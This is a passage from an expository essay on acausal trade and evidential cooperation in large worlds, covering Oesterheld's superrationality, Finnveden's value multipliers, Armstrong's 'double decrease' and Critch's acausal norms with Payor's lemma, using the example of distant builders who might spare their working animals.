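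Grill accepts that some of the intuition behind the Egyptology objection survives his proposal. He finds it implausible that the value of benefiting someone alive today should depend on how well off everyone else is. He finds this less troubling for future people. If we set up a trust fund for someone who will be born in 2207, then learn there will be twice as many people that year as we expected, it doesn't seem strange to him that the benefit should be worth half as much.

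The objection doesn't show that the value of a life can never depend on other people's lives. Tarsney and colleagues mention a view on which inequality is bad between members of the same community. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on the welfare of the child's neighbours, which is much less odd than having it depend on the welfare of ancient Egyptians. The case for separability is stronger when lives have no significant relationship to one another, and causally disconnected lives seem a clear example. If that is right, average welfare is a poor account of what makes the world better, and the causal theorist can set aside this exception when asking what a morally good agent would do. But an agent can still have average welfare as its utility function. Under CDT, the agent should then take the distant strangers' welfare into account, however implausible average welfare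 is as a theory of the good.

### Choosing in a fixed multiverse

People sometimes raise a different argument against acausal trade, which implies that an agent who cares about the whole multiverse has no basis for choosing between her options. On the many-worlds interpretation, the universe as a whole evolves deterministically, so its laws and initial state already fix what the branches contain and how much weight each one has. If an agent wants as many paperclips as possible across all branches, the argument goes, the total is fixed, so all her options have the same expected utility. Only an agent who cares only about her own branch would have reason to prefer one act to another.

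This argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to a single deterministic universe, where it is already fixed whether you will pick up the cup in front of you. Caring only about your own branch wouldn't avoid the problem, since that branch is part of the same fixed whole.

It is a mistake to infer that the total would be the same whatever she did. Suppose there are in fact 1,000 paperclips, ten of which she makes. If she had made none, there would have been 990. Before she decides, she doesn't know which total is the actual one, and her deliberation helps determine it. Leslie, whose universe of doubles is fully deterministic, welcomes the determinism because he thinks quantum randomness would make him partly a puppet of chance. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Oesterheld quotes, compares this kind of decision to schoolchildren working out 507 divided by 13, who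 still have to do the division even though the answer is already fixed.

This restores the agent's ordinary choices but gives her no influence over the choices of distant agents. When a causal decision theorist asks what would have happened if she had acted otherwise, she still holds the distant part of total utility constant. She cannot use the argument from determinism, though, because it would also remove her reasons for acting locally.

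### Becoming a different kind of agent

CDT sometimes recommends giving up CDT. Oesterheld's example adapts a game of Hofstadter's in which each of 20 players can either cooperate, which adds $2 to every other player's winnings, or defect, which adds $5 to her own. They each get $38 if they all cooperate and $5 if they all defect, but defecting is dominant. In Oesterheld's version the payouts are a thousand times higher. A trustworthy being with superhuman powers tells the agent that it will copy her atom by atom tonight, and that she will play against 19 copies of herself tomorrow. It leaves her a book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis.

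If she is a causal decision theorist who doesn't care how much her copies win, she knows she will get $5,000 if she does nothing, because tomorrow none of the 20 will be able to influence the others and all of them will defect. But tonight she can still influence all of them by changing herself before the being copies her. If she hypnotises herself into cooperating, the copies will cooperate too and she will get $38,000, so according to CDT, she should do it.

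She could prepare for each such situation separately, but a general rule would be simpler: in any later situation, do what she would have committed herself to doing if she had considered it now. She would then often act as if she accepted a rival theory, though she would have adopted the rule for its causal effects.

The rule applies only where the commitment has such effects. If the being had copied her yesterday, hypnotising herself tonight would change only her own move and cost her $5,000, so under CDT she shouldn't do it. The compassionate civilisation is in the same position with the builders. They are not copies of it, and nothing it does from now on can affect how they reason. They might correctly predict that it would commit itself to putting up the 30 buildings, but the commitment wouldn't cause the prediction, so under CDT the 20 units of suffering would be a pure loss. Oesterheld,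 who rejects CDT, accepts that this kind of commitment doesn't lead to cooperation with agents in other parts of the multiverse.

He allows a partial exception if the many-worlds interpretation is true. An agent who commits herself today influences her successors in every later branch, even though those branches will soon be unable to affect one another. The exception doesn't cover the builders beyond the cosmic horizon, because they aren't her successors.

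An agent might also suspect that she is a simulation run to predict the real agent's choice. Oesterheld notes that CDT may then recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the simulated agent cares about what the real one receives, because the simulated choice causes the predictor to fill the box. Someone who minds suffering wherever it occurs would meet this condition. But she could influence the builders this way only if they could simulate a civilisation they had never observed and acted on the result. The same uncertainty could also make her vulnerable to threats against simulated copies.

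## The view that agents who decide alike should spare one another

A causal decision theorist among the builders treats the compassionate civilisation's choice as fixed when she compares her own options. But if civilisations that reason like hers tend to reach the same conclusion, her decision is evidence about how distant agents treat the things she cares about, and sparing the animals may serve the builders' own ends. This is the central claim of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Oesterheld proposed it in 2017 as "multiverse-wide superrationality", starting from the same Hofstadter game that he adapted for the agent with the self-hypnosis book.

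### The donation game

In the plain version of the game, twenty people who are not copies of one another receive the same letter, and each replies with C or D without consulting the others. As before, cooperating (C) adds $2 to every other player's winnings, and defecting (D) adds $5 to the sender's own. Each player cares only about her own bank balance.

| | All 19 others send C | All 19 others send D |
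|---|---|---|
| **She sends C** | She gets $38 | She gets $0 |
| **She sends D** | She gets $43 | She gets $5 |

Sending D is dominant, but Hofstadter thought a player should send C. He tells the players that he chose them all for their rationality, so if the puzzle has one rational answer, everyone who works it out will arrive at it. Then either everyone sends C and gets $38 or everyone sends D and gets $5, so C is better. A player could get $43 only by reasoning differently from everyone else, and she has no reason to think she does. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. ("Super" refers to including the other players in the reasoning, as in "superorganism", not to exceptional powers of reason.)

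She might still be tempted to make an exception for herself. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. His reasons for the exception are self-serving, and the other players have reasons just like his, so if he exempts himself, he should expect them to exempt themselves too.

Oesterheld bases his own argument on similarity between the players, since outside a thought experiment there is usually nobody to guarantee that everyone is rational. He doubts that real people are similar enough for one person's choice to determine what the others do, but his argument doesn't require this. If a player's sending C instead of D makes each of the others more likely to send C by d, it raises her expected winnings from them by 19 × $2 × d, or $38d, and costs her $5. Under EDT she should send C if d is above about 0.13.

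Players can lose this reason to cooperate if they learn too much about what the others will do. In another of Oesterheld's variations, a player is about to post her C when a postal worker, who can predict the replies almost perfectly, tells her that 18 of the 19 others will send D. Her own choice now gives her almost no new evidence about theirs, so under EDT she should switch to D. Most of the others are defecting because they have all had similar conversations. The players would have done better if nobody had told them anything, or if they had all followed the policy that looked best beforehand, as updateless agents do.

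Two disconnected civilisations cannot observe each other's choices, so each one's decision can be evidence about the other's.

### From twenty players to a large world

Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few implications for dealings between people on Earth, who usually have much better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. He expects it to matter in a very large universe, which probably contains many agents we can never observe, including some who think about problems like this one as we do. Those agents may have different goals from ours, because two agents can use the same decision theory to pursue different goals, just as each player in the donation game tries to fill their own bank account.

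His main example is an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her and to others who share her values. Or she can produce 100 units for distant agents who care about other things, for instance by creating a society whose members live happily, make art and do science. Considered alone, the first option is clearly better for her.

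Somewhere else, though, there may be an agent who cares mainly about art and about things being interesting. She has already made her world about as interesting as it can be, and she has paid little attention to the wars, blood sports and suffering wild animals in it. She could relieve a great deal of this suffering at little cost to her own aims. If the two agents think alike, the suffering reducer's decision to help is evidence that the art lover will help too. In the simplest case, where their situations mirror each other exactly and they are certain to choose alike, each gives up 1 unit and receives 100. (These figures assume that the two agents' units are comparable.)

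Most agents are much less similar than this. Oesterheld replies that there are so many of them that weak correlations can be enough. Suppose that 99.99 per cent of agents don't correlate with us at all on this question, and that a billion do. If our cooperating makes each of the billion 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more of them to do so. He distinguishes this from a gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. If a box holds a million balls and each draw has a one in a thousand chance of producing a blue one, you can be confident that the box holds many blue balls. Similarly, some extra cooperation is very likely if the distant agents' choices are mostly independent of one another.

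The suffering reducer's choice is also evidence about what other suffering reducers will do. If she turns to art and science, many of them probably will too, and the suffering they would have prevented will occur. Doubling the population doubles this loss along with the gain, so numbers alone do not settle the matter. It depends on how strongly her choice correlates with the choices of agents who want other things, compared with those who want the same things. Critics, including Anthony DiGiovanni, doubt that her choice is strong enough evidence about agents with different values.

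### Applying the argument to harm

The same reasoning covers forbearance, which means refraining from an act that another agent's utility function counts as a loss. Suppose that one civilisation minds suffering and another minds the felling of ancient forests, wherever they grow. The first fells forests for fuel and the second works animals hard, in both cases only because it is cheap. Let c be what a civilisation loses by sparing the other's values, and b what it gains if the other spares its own. Its expected utility, compared with an outcome in which neither holds back, is

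- b × P(the other spares, given that it spares) − c if it spares, and
- b × P(the other spares, given that it does not) if it does not.

If d is the difference between the two probabilities, under EDT the civilisation should spare the other's values when d × b is greater than c. With c = 1 and b = 10, d has to be above 0.1. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured d, b or c for a pair of disconnected agents.

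Oesterheld derives an equivalent condition for two agents who can each reward the other. If each is 80 per cent likely to do whatever the other does, d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the reward must be worth more than five-thirds of what the giver gives up. In the earlier example, the machines leave the builders with ten fewer buildings and the compassionate civilisation's help is worth 30, so d must be above one-third for the builders. The compassionate civilisation would allow 20 units of suffering to avoid 60, so its threshold is also one-third.

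The builders' reason to spare the animals, however, has to come from the prospect of help rather than from mutual forbearance. If the builders want only as many buildings as possible, nobody at a distance can lower their utility, so nobody there can spare them a loss. The inequality is the same whether b is a loss avoided or a gain received.

Oesterheld considers n agents who all decide alike. Each can produce some amount of value for itself, or another amount for each of k others chosen at random. If everyone helps, each agent can expect to be helped k times, so helping is better only when k times the amount given to each recipient exceeds the amount an agent could have produced for itself. This calculation gives no priority to an agent's own values. Oesterheld concludes that all the cooperating agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, each in its own region.

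He argues that the weights should be impartial. If two agents in symmetrical positions both favour their own values, each will sometimes take x units for itself when it could have given the other slightly more than x. Both would gain if they both gave up this bias. He admits that he has no general proof that biased weights leave everyone worse off than necessary. Choosing impartial weights is also hard when agents differ in power and circumstances. Johannes Treutlein has since modelled this as a bargaining problem.

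Builders who gave equal weight to buildings and to avoiding suffering would accept ten fewer buildings to prevent 60 units of suffering. If switching to machines meant 70 fewer buildings, they would keep using animals. ECL therefore gives them a reason to avoid harm when they would give up little by doing so, but it doesn't forbid the harm.

The builders' animals also matter to the argument only because distant agents care how they are treated. Oesterheld illustrates this reliance on agents' preferences with a donation game for 20 sadists, who play for hours in which to torture someone. If they decide alike, they should cooperate, because they will then get more hours between them, even though defecting would be morally better.

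The builders could hardly fake their restraint. When people cooperate to win a good reputation, looking cooperative can be enough, and a kindness nobody notices may be wasted. But nobody is watching the builders, and they gain only from what their decision indicates about other agents. If they make a token effort and look for ways around it, they should expect agents who reason as they do to make token efforts too.

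### Cooperation without reciprocity

The argument so far does not require the agent who benefits from forbearance to be the one who repays it. Oesterheld illustrates this with a circle of six players, each of whom can either give the next player $5 or take $2 for herself. Nobody can reward the person who might reward her. If the game were repeated, players could in principle pass good conduct round the circle to the player behind the one who started it, but a single player who failed to pass it on would break the chain. Superrational players don't depend on such a chain, because each gives the $5 if, by the rule above, doing so raises the probability that the player behind her does the same by at least 0.4.

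In a line of players, nobody can give to anyone behind her, so the first player can't receive anything and the last can't give anything. But if the line is long and nobody knows her place in it, each player probably has someone behind her in much the same position, and she should give. If the players do know their places, cooperation can unravel. The first has nobody behind her, so she takes the $2. The second works this out and does the same, as does each later player in turn. Updateless players would still give, because giving was the best policy before they learned their places.

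Oesterheld applies the point to a civilisation that meets a much weaker one. The stronger civilisation's leader is advised to destroy the weaker one and take its resources, since it could never retaliate. But civilisations hide from each other, so the leader doesn't know where hers ranks in strength. If she destroys the weaker civilisation, that is evidence that even stronger ones would make the same choice and might destroy hers. She therefore has a reason to hold back even though the weaker civilisation can do nothing for her.

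This arrangement is much looser than a deal. In acausal trade, as Oesterheld describes it, agents need models of each other, and each has to predict a partner who is also predicting it. An agent who relies on similarity doesn't have to identify a particular partner. It only needs to think that its way of reasoning is common enough, and to have some idea of what others who reason that way care about.

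Oesterheld thinks an agent can safely leave out only those who don't cooperate on superrational grounds themselves. Agents who do cooperate know that this exclusion will never apply to them, so it gives them no reason to withhold help from one another. He thinks excluding anyone else is risky, because agents who look for exclusions that favour them should expect others to do the same. ECL would therefore give the builders no reason to spare their animals if everyone who minds suffering were a causal decision theorist. If only some were, the causal theorists would benefit too, since the builders can't reduce suffering for one group and not the other.

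### Agents with only local concerns

The arrangement also leaves out agents who care only about their own region, since nobody elsewhere can harm or help them. For them, b in the rule above is zero, so no value of d can make d × b greater than c. They have no reason of this kind to spare anyone, so our decision to spare others for such a reason is no evidence of what they will do. Lukas Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* therefore sets our influence on such civilisations at zero, which removes them from its calculations.

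Not knowing about distant agents is different from not caring about them. Oesterheld imagines a universe with laws so simple that its inhabitants see no reason to believe other universes exist. They cooperate superrationally among themselves but never think of extending this cooperation to other universes. He thinks agents in more complicated universes still have good reason to serve any preferences these inhabitants have about what happens elsewhere, because those agents may themselves depend on help from someone whose existence they can't infer.

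The practical importance of ECL depends on how many people have such far-reaching concerns, which is an open question. In a discussion under the explainer *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, one reader suggests that many people are sceptical of ECL because they don't care much about distant events. In reply, a defender of ECL accepts that it assumes such concern and would be much less relevant to action without it.

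### What proponents recommend

Oesterheld can't tell which side distant agents would take on most questions, such as the legalisation of marijuana, so he looks for acts that a wide range of them would welcome. Many value systems differ on the best future, but suffering, war, premature death and extinction are bad under nearly all of them, so avoiding these is a promising way to serve unknown agents. He pictures a distant civilisation of billions of happy, law-abiding and artistic beings who each year enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent ones. He suspects that many of the people who care about such remote creatures at all would also care about the victims and think much less of the civilisation. He adds that many distant agents may judge humanity the same way if it goes on mistreating animals. This is a guess about alien values by someone whose own priority is preventing suffering,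 but the argument requires only that a fair number of distant agents object to such mistreatment.

He also recommends helping others cooperate. Suppose two factions on Earth are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both factions' values are equally common elsewhere, an outsider who accepts ECL should add the two payoffs. The total is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so she has a reason to urge each side to cooperate even if she cares about neither.

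People who are themselves in such a contest should put less into winning it. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden describes a supporter of faction A who can either fight faction B for influence or work on something both factions want. Supporters of B on some other planet probably have to choose between fighting A and working on the shared goal. If she works on the shared goal, A loses a little influence on her planet, but she has evidence that B's supporters elsewhere are holding back too. He applies this to people who want to fill the future with good things and people who mainly want to prevent terrible ones. Each group should avoid acts that would advance its own aims but considerably set back the other's. He thinks his decisions are at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do, and infers that he should give those other people's values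 at least 10 per cent of the weight he gives his own.

In his best-known figures, Finnveden estimates how much ECL multiplies the value of getting misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) to treat alien civilisations better. People might do this by keeping spite out of an AI's values, or by preventing it from making rash commitments early on. He does not estimate how valuable such work is to begin with.

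Let s be the average overlap between our values and those of other civilisations, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. Without ECL, a benefit of one unit to a random civilisation is worth s to us. Let r be the strength of our correlation with civilisations that don't share our values, as a fraction of its strength with those that do. With ECL, the same benefit is worth s + r(1 − s), so the multiplier is

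1 + r(1 − s)/s.

To estimate s, Finnveden gives a one-in-three chance that his values will turn out to be fairly simple, in which case he guesses that a third of evolved civilisations share them. Otherwise they are complex, and he would value benefits to other civilisations at 10 per cent of benefits to his own. This makes s about 18 per cent. He sets r at one-third, though he says he feels pretty clueless about it. With these inputs, the value of the benefit rises from 0.18 to about 0.45, a multiplier of about 2.5. He warns readers not to take the numbers too seriously and suspects that after more thought he would settle on a multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

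His model leaves out civilisations with purely local preferences and those controlled by misaligned AI. He thinks including the latter as partners would at most double the value of such work. The model also assumes that other civilisations face a comparable choice on comparable terms, an assumption he calls a bit shaky.

The multiplier depends heavily on how much someone cared about aliens beforehand. If r stays at one-third, the multiplier is 34 when s is 1 per cent but only 1.3 when s is 50 per cent. The final weight each person gives to a random civilisation differs much less, at 0.34 and 0.67. A large multiplier may therefore reflect only a low starting point. If r is zero, ECL adds nothing, whatever s is.

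More recently, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) recommended encouraging ECL as a way to fund things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose an agent can spend a dollar either on simulations of herself, which only she and her exact copies value, or on something that agents everywhere value a little. If she spends it on the simulations, she values only the matching spending of her copies. If she spends it on the widely valued thing, every agent whose decision correlates with hers adds to something she wants. Her gain from switching to the widely valued thing is the number of correlated agents who share her widely held values divided by the number who share her private ones. If that ratio is a million, she should switch even if she values the simulations a thousand times as much.

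People free-ride on ordinary public goods because each would like the others to pay. Forethought argues that ECL removes this incentive, because an agent who keeps her dollar should expect those who decide as she does to keep theirs. Even a dictator of the whole planet would have a reason to contribute. The calculation assumes that doubling the amount of a good always doubles its value to the agent. The widely shared goal could also be a bad one, such as sadism. The authors disagree about how large the multiplier is because they disagree about how closely an agent's values are tied to the way she decides. If nearly everyone who decides as she does also shares her private values, the multiplier is close to one and she should keep her dollar.

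## The view that separated agents can bargain and share norms

ECL works only if agents with different values decide alike. If they don't, the builders' choice is almost no evidence about the compassionate civilisation's. The builders could still have a reason to spare their animals if they could work out that the compassionate civilisation would put up buildings for them if, and only if, it predicted that they would spare the animals. This is acausal trade in Armstrong's sense. The two partners can differ in any way, provided that each can predict the other.

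### Trade by prediction

The essay *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) presents such deals as ordinary trades made with unusually little information. In its example, a student of history finds evidence of an ancient civilisation that cared a great deal about having apples in particular places and would give to charity in return. She knows of nothing that destroyed it, so she puts an apple in the right spot, expecting a descendant of that civilisation to send fifty dollars to a charity she likes. She never meets the descendant or learns whether the money arrived.

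One commenter replies that this example still involves some causation, because the descendant may look for the apple. If he can't look, he donates only because he thinks someone like her probably exists and probably leaves apples. But then she gets the donation even if she eats the apple, so the commenter asks why she would leave it.

She has a reason to leave the apple only if his prediction depends on how she actually decides. If he predicts her choice by working accurately through her reasoning, then according to FDT, he would have foreseen a decision to eat it and kept his money. If he relies instead on a rough statistic about historians, her reasoning doesn't affect his estimate, and she should eat it. Under CDT, she should eat it in both cases. A trade between the builders and the compassionate civilisation requires each side's prediction to depend on how the other actually decides.

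Twins can cooperate because they are alike, whereas strangers would have to know a great deal about each other. Another commenter thinks this is hopeless. Each side can only infer what the other is like from its general picture of the universe, and there are far more possible civilisations than atoms in the visible universe, too many for even a superintelligence to predict one by one. For every civilisation that wants apples in a certain spot, there may be another that hates having them there. Armstrong accepts that distant partners exist "only in our heads" and that any estimate of what they want involves extreme guesswork, but he thinks a lot of trade may still happen if there are enough potential partners.

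### The double decrease

Armstrong worked out how doubt about a partner affects a trade. Two agents know each other's utility functions and follow functional decision theory. Each can raise the other's utility, cheaply at first and then at a growing cost. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by x, raising it further costs the agent x per unit. Raising it by h in total therefore costs

∫₀ʰ x dx = h²/2.

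If both agents are certain to exist, each helps the other by 1 unit. Further help would lower the giver's utility by more than it raised the receiver's. Each loses 0.5 by helping and gains 1 from the other's help, for a net gain of 0.5.

Now suppose each agent knows that it exists but assigns only probability q to the other's existence. If both follow the rule "help by h", each expects to gain qh − h²/2. This is largest when h = q, so each helps until the marginal loss from helping reaches q. Each gives up q²/2 and expects q² in return, for an expected net gain of q²/2.

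| Probability that the other exists | Help each gives | Cost to the giver | Expected help received | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

When the probability that the partner exists halves, the expected gain falls to a quarter. This is because the partner has the same doubt about the first agent, so even if it exists, it gives half as much. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". Doubts about what the partner wants, whether it will defect or whether the two could agree on terms have a similar effect. As agents become more confident in each other, their expected gains rise more than proportionally.

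If an agent knows that n others exist and has to help each of them separately, it gains n/2, so having fewer partners lowers its gain proportionally and does not by itself produce a double decrease. The loss is steeper when helping several agents together takes fewer resources than helping each separately. For instance, making a staple green serves both an agent who counts staples and an agent who likes green things. A smaller network has fewer opportunities to help several agents at once, so its members also do less for each other.

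The result also depends on how quickly the returns to help diminish. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) models two types of agent that can each spend resources on their own aims or on the other type's. Treutlein lowered each type's estimate of how common the other was from a half to zero. When the value of an aim grew with the square root of the resources spent on it, the gains from trade fell roughly with the square of the estimate, as in Armstrong's example. They fell more slowly when value grew with the logarithm, which makes the first resources spent on an aim much more valuable than later ones. Treutlein's model covers ECL, but he thinks bargaining matters in much the same way to agents who trade by predicting each other.

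Agents with rare values do badly in either case. Such an agent can be certain that she exists, but she can't tell distant agents, so they will go on treating her as improbable. Because she can work this out, she should expect little from them and has less reason to help them.

### Forbearance as payment

Armstrong's two agents benefit each other. His calculation can be extended to agents who trade by doing each other less harm, although he doesn't extend it himself.

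Suppose the civilisation that cares about suffering fells ancient forests for fuel, and the one that cares about forests works its animals hard. Each one's ordinary activity lowers the other's utility by 2 units, and reducing the harm requires giving up utility at the same rising rate as helping did before. If both are certain to exist (q = 1), each removes 1 unit of harm and gives up 0.5 units of its own utility. At q = 0.5, each removes only 0.5 units of harm, gives up 0.125, and expects a net gain of 0.125. If the other civilisation does exist, it still loses 1.5 units from the harm, instead of the 1 unit it would lose if its existence were certain. Uncertainty about whether a harmed civilisation exists therefore leaves it worse off if it does.

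Forbearance also has a limit that help may not have, since an agent can't do less than no harm. If each civilisation's activity lowered the other's utility by only 0.3 units, each would stop it entirely, losing 0.045 units itself, as long as it thought the other at least 30 per cent likely to exist. Greater confidence would not lead either of them to forbear more.

Opposed agents, each of whom would rather the other did nothing than maximise a mix of their utilities, may have only inaction to offer each other. Armstrong makes this point briefly, and his agents who disagree about green can illustrate it. Suppose one of them paints 30 things green in its room and the other scrapes 30 green things clean in its own. Each puts in effort that it values at 10 units. The effects on the amount of green cancel out, so each ends up 10 units worse off than if neither had acted. But each would do best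 if it acted and the other didn't, since it would gain 30 units and lose only 10 in effort. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each needs to predict that the other will stop only if it stops too.

Neither agent could make a better offer by working for the other. If the first agent scraped moss off its own walls to please the second, it would lose as much from having less green as the second gained, and it would also spend effort. If painting and scraping took no effort, the agents would have nothing to trade, because whatever one gained the other would lose. Opposed agents can make a deal only if doing nothing serves some other interest they have, even if that is just saving effort.

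The forest-feller cuts down trees because it wants fuel, and would do so even if nobody minded. This distinguishes it from an extortionist, although an agent that gets something in return for stopping harm may look like one.

### Deals made before anyone exists

An existing agent discounts what it does for a partner that may not exist, and the partner does the same. Armstrong asks in *Acausal trade* what would happen if they could settle the terms before either of them existed. He imagines a disembodied soul for each utility function. The souls negotiate before the universe begins, without knowing which of them will ever have a body. (This is a version of John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it.)

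The souls might agree that whoever comes to exist will maximise the sum of all their utility functions, each weighted by the probability that its owner exists. If two agents are equally likely to exist, their utilities count equally, and each one that comes to exist increases the other's utility function by the full unit, however small q is. Before the universe begins, each soul expects to receive q units of help and give up q × 0.5, a net gain of q/2. Halving q only halves this gain, so there is no double decrease.

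The bargain looks much worse to an agent that already exists. At q = 0.2, the agent must give up 0.5 for certain and can expect only 0.2 in return. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong compares the deal to insurance against never existing, and argues that this insurance always comes too late. An agent that might meet Newcomb's predictor can profit by becoming a one-boxer beforehand, but no agent can change itself before it exists. By the time it could accept the souls' bargain, it already exists and doesn't need the insurance.

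He asks us to imagine learning that we had had an even chance of being born with radically different and stupid values. He sees no reason to serve those values now. The souls' bargain would also require the fuel-burning civilisation to spare its forests for forest-lovers who might have existed, even if none ever did. If we instead count a utility function only when its owner exists at some time, this odd duty disappears, but the double decrease returns.

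An updateless agent might not accept this argument. If her own existence counts as one of the observations she sets aside when choosing a policy, she may have to keep a bargain that now brings her only a loss. Armstrong replies that an agent who has not accepted such a bargain would never gain by changing her mind. He also asks how agents could agree on the probabilities of all the agents that might have existed, and how much effort they would owe to logically impossible ones.

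He allows for exceptions. A large network of existing agents could make the bargain profitable to keep by enforcing it. A simulation in which the agents actually negotiated before they existed could also make it profitable, if an agent was unsure whether she was the simulated negotiator. And if every possible world is real, those who might have existed here do exist somewhere else, and an agent who cares about what happens there can bargain with them by ordinary acausal trade.

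### From trades to norms

In a common story about acausal trade, two civilisations simulate each other, including each other's simulations, and so on. Each learns from its simulation what the other would do and what it would want in return. In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that this story is misleading about what separated agents could achieve. He calls his alternative "acausal normalcy".

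Critch first argues against relying on simulation. A simulation that contains a simulation of itself never finishes, and even a few layers would take enormous computing power. Arguments can refer to other arguments, and even to themselves, without running them. Critch therefore expects civilisations to reason about each other, much as someone can work out that two honest people will keep a promise without imagining every thought they will have. Some critics think he goes too far. One reader points out that a simulation could fill in an assumed result instead of running every layer, and suspects that civilisations would run at least a few simulations alongside their other reasoning.

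Critch also thinks looking for a single partner is inefficient. A civilisation that made paperclips for one distant paperclip-lover would, at best, be rewarded by that one. It would do better to produce something a great many civilisations value, so that they would all have reason to reward it. This partly answers the complaint that for every civilisation that wants an apple in a certain spot, another may want it gone. An aversion that most civilisations share won't cancel out the way such peculiar demands may. The builders would only need to estimate how widely other civilisations object to suffering, without predicting the compassionate civilisation in particular.

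Finally, he thinks these civilisations form something more like a society than a market. They can agree on norms as well as trades, including norms against externalities, the costs that one party's activity imposes on others. They can also refuse certain kinds of trade. Each civilisation has some influence on which norms prevail. Reasoners elsewhere can more easily converge on a rule that is already common, and their convergence makes it more common. A trade would give the builders a particular return for switching to machines, whereas a norm would make sparing animals something civilisations generally expect of each other.

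According to Critch, people have long done something like this under the name of moral philosophy. Someone who asks whether a rule should be a norm is also asking whether others who reflected on the same question would support it. He doesn't expect such norms to enforce themselves. People often treat each other badly, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey the norms. He does think the norms would permit a species to try to survive, since most existing species want to go on existing and would not have agreed to a rule against it.

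### Payor's lemma

If each member of a group will cooperate only after checking that the rest will, this circularity seems to prevent anyone from going first. Critch's answer relies on a short result in logic by James Payor, which *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) restates in words.

Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates", and let □x mean that the group can verify x, in the sense that it can prove it. The group is trustworthy, in a special sense, if □x → x: if it verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. This is not trivial, because a program that checks proofs can have bugs and a group of people can misunderstand itself. The symbol ⊢ means "it is provable that". Payor's lemma is then:

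If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

In words, if the members provably cooperate once they have verified that the group is trustworthy, then they provably cooperate. Besides ordinary logic, the proof needs two rules about □. The first, necessitation, is that anything provable is provably provable. The second, distributivity, is that if the group can prove an implication and its first part, it can prove its second part.

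| Step | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢ x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. | If x is true, anything implies it. |
| 2 | ⊢ □x → □(□x → x) | If the group verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. | Both rules, applied to step 1 |
| 3 | ⊢ □(□x → x) → x | If the group is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. | Assumption |
| 4 | ⊢ □x → x | The group is trustworthy. | Steps 2 and 3 |
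| 5 | ⊢ □(□x → x) | The group is verifiably trustworthy. | Necessitation, applied to step 4 |
| 6 | ⊢ x | The group cooperates. | Steps 3 and 5 |

Nobody has to go first, because the members have only said what they would do if they verified that the group was trustworthy, and from this they can prove that it is. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) compares this to an assurance contract, in which people pledge money to a project on condition that enough others do. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project is funded.

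Logicians could already reach this kind of result with FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but the proof uses Löb's theorem, which is harder to prove than Payor's lemma. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch uses Payor's lemma to show that three agents with different proof systems will all cooperate if each one cooperates upon verifying that the group is trustworthy. He says the argument takes about six lines, compared with eighteen for one that first proves Löb's theorem. A commenter there shows that a similar rule for two agents can't be exploited, because an agent that follows it cooperates only if its partner provably does too.

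The newer argument is also easier to follow as reasoning about another mind. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) describes an agent that imagines its opponent imagining it, which takes two levels of imagination. The same method needs four for the older FairBot. The two programs may still behave the same way. *Is there only one FairBot?* treats Payor's condition for cooperating as equivalent to the original FairBot's. If they are equivalent, Payor has found a simpler route to a result that logicians already had.

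The lemma shows that mutual checking need not go on for ever. But to apply it to the builders and the compassionate civilisation, we would have to know that both are disposed to cooperate if they verify that the pair is trustworthy, which step 3 assumes. A reader of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation* asks why an agent would give itself such a disposition. The answer given there is that if Alice sees that Bob's decision depends on what he concludes about her, she can treat his conclusion as something her own decision settles, and cooperate if that would lead him to cooperate too. A causal decision theorist would reject this, since Alice doesn't cause Bob's conclusion.

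The agents in the proof also know each other's decision rules exactly, as two programs might if each could read the other's code. Distant civilisations can only assign probabilities to each other's rules, and *Comparing Payor & Löb* describes cooperation based on Löb's theorem as very fragile under uncertainty. A small difference in the strength of two agents' proof systems can stop them cooperating, even if each is confident that both systems are sound. Payor's lemma may work better under uncertainty. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that the lemma's proof uses only the weakest standard rules for □, and *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* gives a version for probabilities, but describes that theorem as very limited evidence that the approach works in general. In May 2026, the reference entry *Payor's Lemma* still described cooperation under uncertainty as something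 the lemma would provide "if it works out". Even with certainty, searching for the proofs may take an impractical amount of computation.

The lemma can help to explain how a norm might sustain itself, but even a probabilistic version would not show which norm the civilisations should agree on. The "cooperation" in the proof is a statement x that someone has defined beforehand, and the six steps are valid for any x. Suppose x is "everyone goes on felling ancient forests". If the members provably go on felling once they have verified that the group is trustworthy in this respect, then they provably go on felling. The commenter who mentions assurance contracts warns that when x is bad, acting on one's belief in x is a harmful kind of fatalism.

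### Norms against the worst outcomes

A reader of Critch's essay mentions a candidate norm from *Project Lawful*, a long work of online fiction. Agents who coordinate acausally would probably agree not to "pessimise" one another's utility functions (make their values as low as possible). They might also agree to prevent others from doing so.

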